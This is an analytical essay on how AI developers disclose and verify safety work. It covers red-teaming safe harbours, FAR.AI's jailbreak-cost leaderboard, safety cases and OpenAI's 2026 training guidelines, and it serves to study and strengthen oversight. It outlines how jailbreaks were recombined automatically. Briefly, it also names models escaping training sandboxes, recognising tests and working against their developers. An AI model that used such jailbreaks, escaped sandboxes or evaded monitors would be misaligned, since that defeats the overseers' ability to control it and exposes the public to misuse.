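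Publishing a model's parameters doesn't make a company open about safety either. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, the system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer wrote that DeepSeek might have run some without reporting them, and that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

Spelda and Stritecky point to a framework by Kapoor and colleagues for weighing these risks. Kapoor and colleagues ask how much an open model adds to what attackers could already do with closed models or older technology. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed without the open model and 21 with it. The added risk is then 1 in 1,000, which the developer can compare with the benefits. But the estimate has to allow for any changes people might later make to the model, because a release can't be undone.

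A developer could publish its data and methods, which provide most of the benefit to testers, and keep the parameters private, since they carry most of the risk of misuse. But outsiders would still need the developer's permission to run tests, and rivals would learn how it builds its models.

### Protecting researchers and sharing what they find

Outsiders who test a closed model risk losing their accounts and may face legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researchers followed established practices for disclosing security vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for this work. The second commitment could have protected the laboratory that lost access to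 OpenAI's models after its safety tests triggered the company's rules.

The proposal would make testing more independent, and Spelda and Stritecky expect it to bring in a wider range of people. It is hard to tell who is acting in good faith, though, since a researcher and an attacker may type the same prompt. The most important condition in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* is that companies shouldn't decide this "at the sole discretion" of their own staff, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. An outside body could register researchers in advance, but that might exclude people like the student at DEF CON who asked about her home town.

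Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. Spelda and Stritecky cite Zou and colleagues, who found that one kind of attack worked on a range of models. If a researcher reports such a flaw to only one company, the other companies' customers remain exposed.

With shared reporting, a researcher would file one report in a standard format, and every affected developer would receive it. The report would identify the versions tested, describe the harm and explain how to reproduce the failure. It could also set a date for publication, so that companies couldn't delay indefinitely. But a collection of working attacks would be valuable to criminals, so somebody would have to control access to it. Companies would also need to exempt safety problems from their confidentiality agreements, which have already led some contractors to keep quiet about flaws.

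### Fixed formats for reports

Feffer and colleagues compiled a set of questions for developers to answer about each stage of red teaming. A fixed list improves disclosure by making omissions easier to notice. If a developer doesn't report which risks the testers left out, for example, readers will see that the question is unanswered.

It also makes vague descriptions easier to compare. Suppose two companies claim "extensive red teaming". One employed ten experts full-time for six months, or about 9,000 hours of work. The other gave 1,000 crowdworkers 40 minutes each, or fewer than 700 hours. The crowdworkers might still find harms that the experts would miss, so a useful form would record who the testers were as well as how long they worked.

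System cards mostly describe a model at the time of release. Spelda and Stritecky recommend adding "reward reports", an idea from Krendl Gilbert and colleagues, which developers would keep up to date. A reward report covers how the system works, how people encounter it, what its training rewards and what audits have found. For example, it might record that a developer replaced its human raters with an AI model in March and that harmful answers became more common in April. Readers could then connect the two changes, which they couldn't do from a system card published in January.

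Even with a better form, a company could give false answers, or accurate answers about easy tests it chose. These formats therefore work best when somebody outside the company can compare the entries with the original records.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has tried to measure the strength of different companies' safeguards on one scale. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026, describes tests of four models under identical conditions. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that recombined those parts automatically. They then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

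The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For each model, they estimated how much an attacker using their toolkit would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
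| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested, or $24 for cyber alone |

Testers who find no successful attack can still estimate the minimum cost of one. By the 3/n rule, if they spent $42,000 on independent one-dollar attempts and all of them failed, the success rate would be below about 1 in 14,000. An attacker would then have to spend more than $14,000 on average to succeed. FAR.AI may have calculated its figure differently, but any such estimate applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

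The leaderboard improves independence and disclosure because someone other than the developers ran the tests and published comparable results. A company that compares its new model only with its previous one can report progress even if both are easy to break. The results also help explain why one company's strong safeguards may not protect the public, since an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead. The danger then depends on how capable Grok is.

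FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that some developer's existing defences already stop, so a company that fails can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet it.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that its main figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. The threshold for a universal jailbreak is three-quarters of dangerous requests, so an attack that worked on 70 per cent wouldn't count. The leaderboard covers only deliberate misuse, so a model could do very well on it and still give nurses wrong doses.

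FAR.AI kept some of its attacks secret. This makes it harder for developers to train their models just to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from checking every part of the result.

### Building a safety case

In a safety case, the developer argues that one system is safe enough for one use, and sets out the evidence so that others can look for gaps. A leaderboard instead uses the same tests for every model. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

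Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that tells nurses how much of a medicine to give a child. A very small safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3 of the assistant, answering this hospital's nurses about common medicines |
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers give a nurse a wrong dose |
| Argument | A nurse sees a wrong dose only if the model makes an error and a separate checking program misses it |
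| Evidence about the model | Pharmacists found no wrong doses in its answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions |
| Evidence about the checker | In a trial, the program caught all 100 wrong doses |
| Assumption | The checker is as good at catching the model's own errors as it was at catching those in the trial |

By the 3/n rule, the model's error rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and the checker misses fewer than about 3 in 100 errors. Multiplying these gives 9 in 100,000, just under the limit of 10 in 100,000. Each bound has 95 per cent confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold.

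The assumption is the weak point. If the model and the checker both rely on the same outdated dosing reference, the checker may miss every error the model makes. The upper bound then goes back to 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the limit. A reviewer can see this from the table and ask where the two systems get their doses. This isn't possible with a statement that the assistant "has passed extensive safety testing", because it includes no specific assumption to question.

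Safety cases for the most advanced models are much harder to write. Anthropic says a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages, and has published only sketches of possible arguments. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Developers can't estimate that probability by counting catastrophes in a sample, the way a hospital can count wrong doses in a sample of 1,000.

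Developers have therefore often argued that a model isn't capable of causing the catastrophe in question. This argument was reasonable when AISI took up safety cases in 2024 because, as AISI explained, models then lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. The argument no longer works for the risk of hacking with a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated at its Critical level. The developer must instead show that its safeguards will hold against people trying to defeat them.

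### Writing the argument to fit the conclusion

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely justifies a decision already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) consider the tests behind existing proposals rigorous, but warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers could still produce paper safety. Like Khlaaf and West, they object that AI researchers have borrowed a term from safety engineering without much of the practice behind it.

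Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that many of the proposals for AI have the developer write the safety case after training, to justify a release. In hazardous industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing the system and revise it until they retire the system. When the developer writes it after training, the argument amounts to saying that the model is safe because the developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with tests as only one part of the argument.

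An AI developer that followed these proposals would list the hazards and set an acceptable level of risk before training. It might then change the training to limit what the model learns about biological weapons, and might reject a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. The developer would record these decisions in the safety case and keep checking after release whether the assumptions in it still held.

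Starting a safety case early makes it harder to fit the argument to the conclusion. The hospital's supplier couldn't find an error rate of 1 in 2,000 and then claim that its limit had always been 1 in 1,000. But a developer that wants to release a model can still choose a generous limit at the start, or keep looking for an argument until one works. Feakins and colleagues also mention that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

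Researchers disagree about whether to turn accepted arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues reject fixed standards because safety cases are supposed to adapt to each system and setting. They have a point, but the same flexibility lets a developer choose the argument that suits it. A regulator could combine both approaches by letting developers write their own arguments but requiring them to include results from fixed tests, such as FAR.AI's, as evidence.

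The other remedy is to review the safety case alongside a "risk case", which sets out the reasons to think the system dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows whether a second document, written by people with no stake in the release, would expose a weak argument. The idea seems worth trying for AI, because otherwise the developer chooses both the conclusion and the evidence.

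### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. It said that before such training, its documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. But it called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards", which is weaker than a requirement. The guidelines don't cover how employees or customers use the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

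Many of the measures would produce evidence needed for a safety case. OpenAI recommends reviewing training data by hand as well as with AI agents, and attacking its own sandboxes, the closed environments where agents train, to find ways out. It would monitor agents live and automatically pause a run before it caused harm. It would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that investigators could rely on the records after an incident. It would also limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and stop training if the model exceeded those limits.

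Another measure directly addresses paper safety. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that the guidelines include "pre-mortems", in which staff suggest reasons why a run might go wrong. Military red teams use a similar technique. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then have to approve the run. The blogger would also give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto, and would treat an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The blogger considers the full list far better than current practice, but doubts that it would make a convincing safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

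By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its first embedded assessors, from four outside organisations, will examine some of the same questions, though researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access falls far short of what the company had promised. Apollo Research, for example, will assess four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another assessor, Transluce, will see safety case documents but can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The public still won't be able to check the safety arguments for those models.

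On 30 November, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards are sufficient before building anything more powerful (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A common rule would also reduce the commercial cost of caution, which OpenAI said it had incurred when it paused training in September.

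OpenAI suggested comparing models by their perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Developers might agree, for instance, not to train a model below a perplexity of 6 until their monitors catch 99 per cent of staged violations. They would all have to measure perplexity on the same text in the same way. Even then, two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how well they hack, because reinforcement learning can improve that skill without making a model better at predicting text.

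Someone would also have to decide whether a company had met the conditions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. This body could check the evidence behind each safety case, but it would be judging its own founders. Its independence would depend on who appoints its staff and whether it can publish findings that a founder has crossed a limit.
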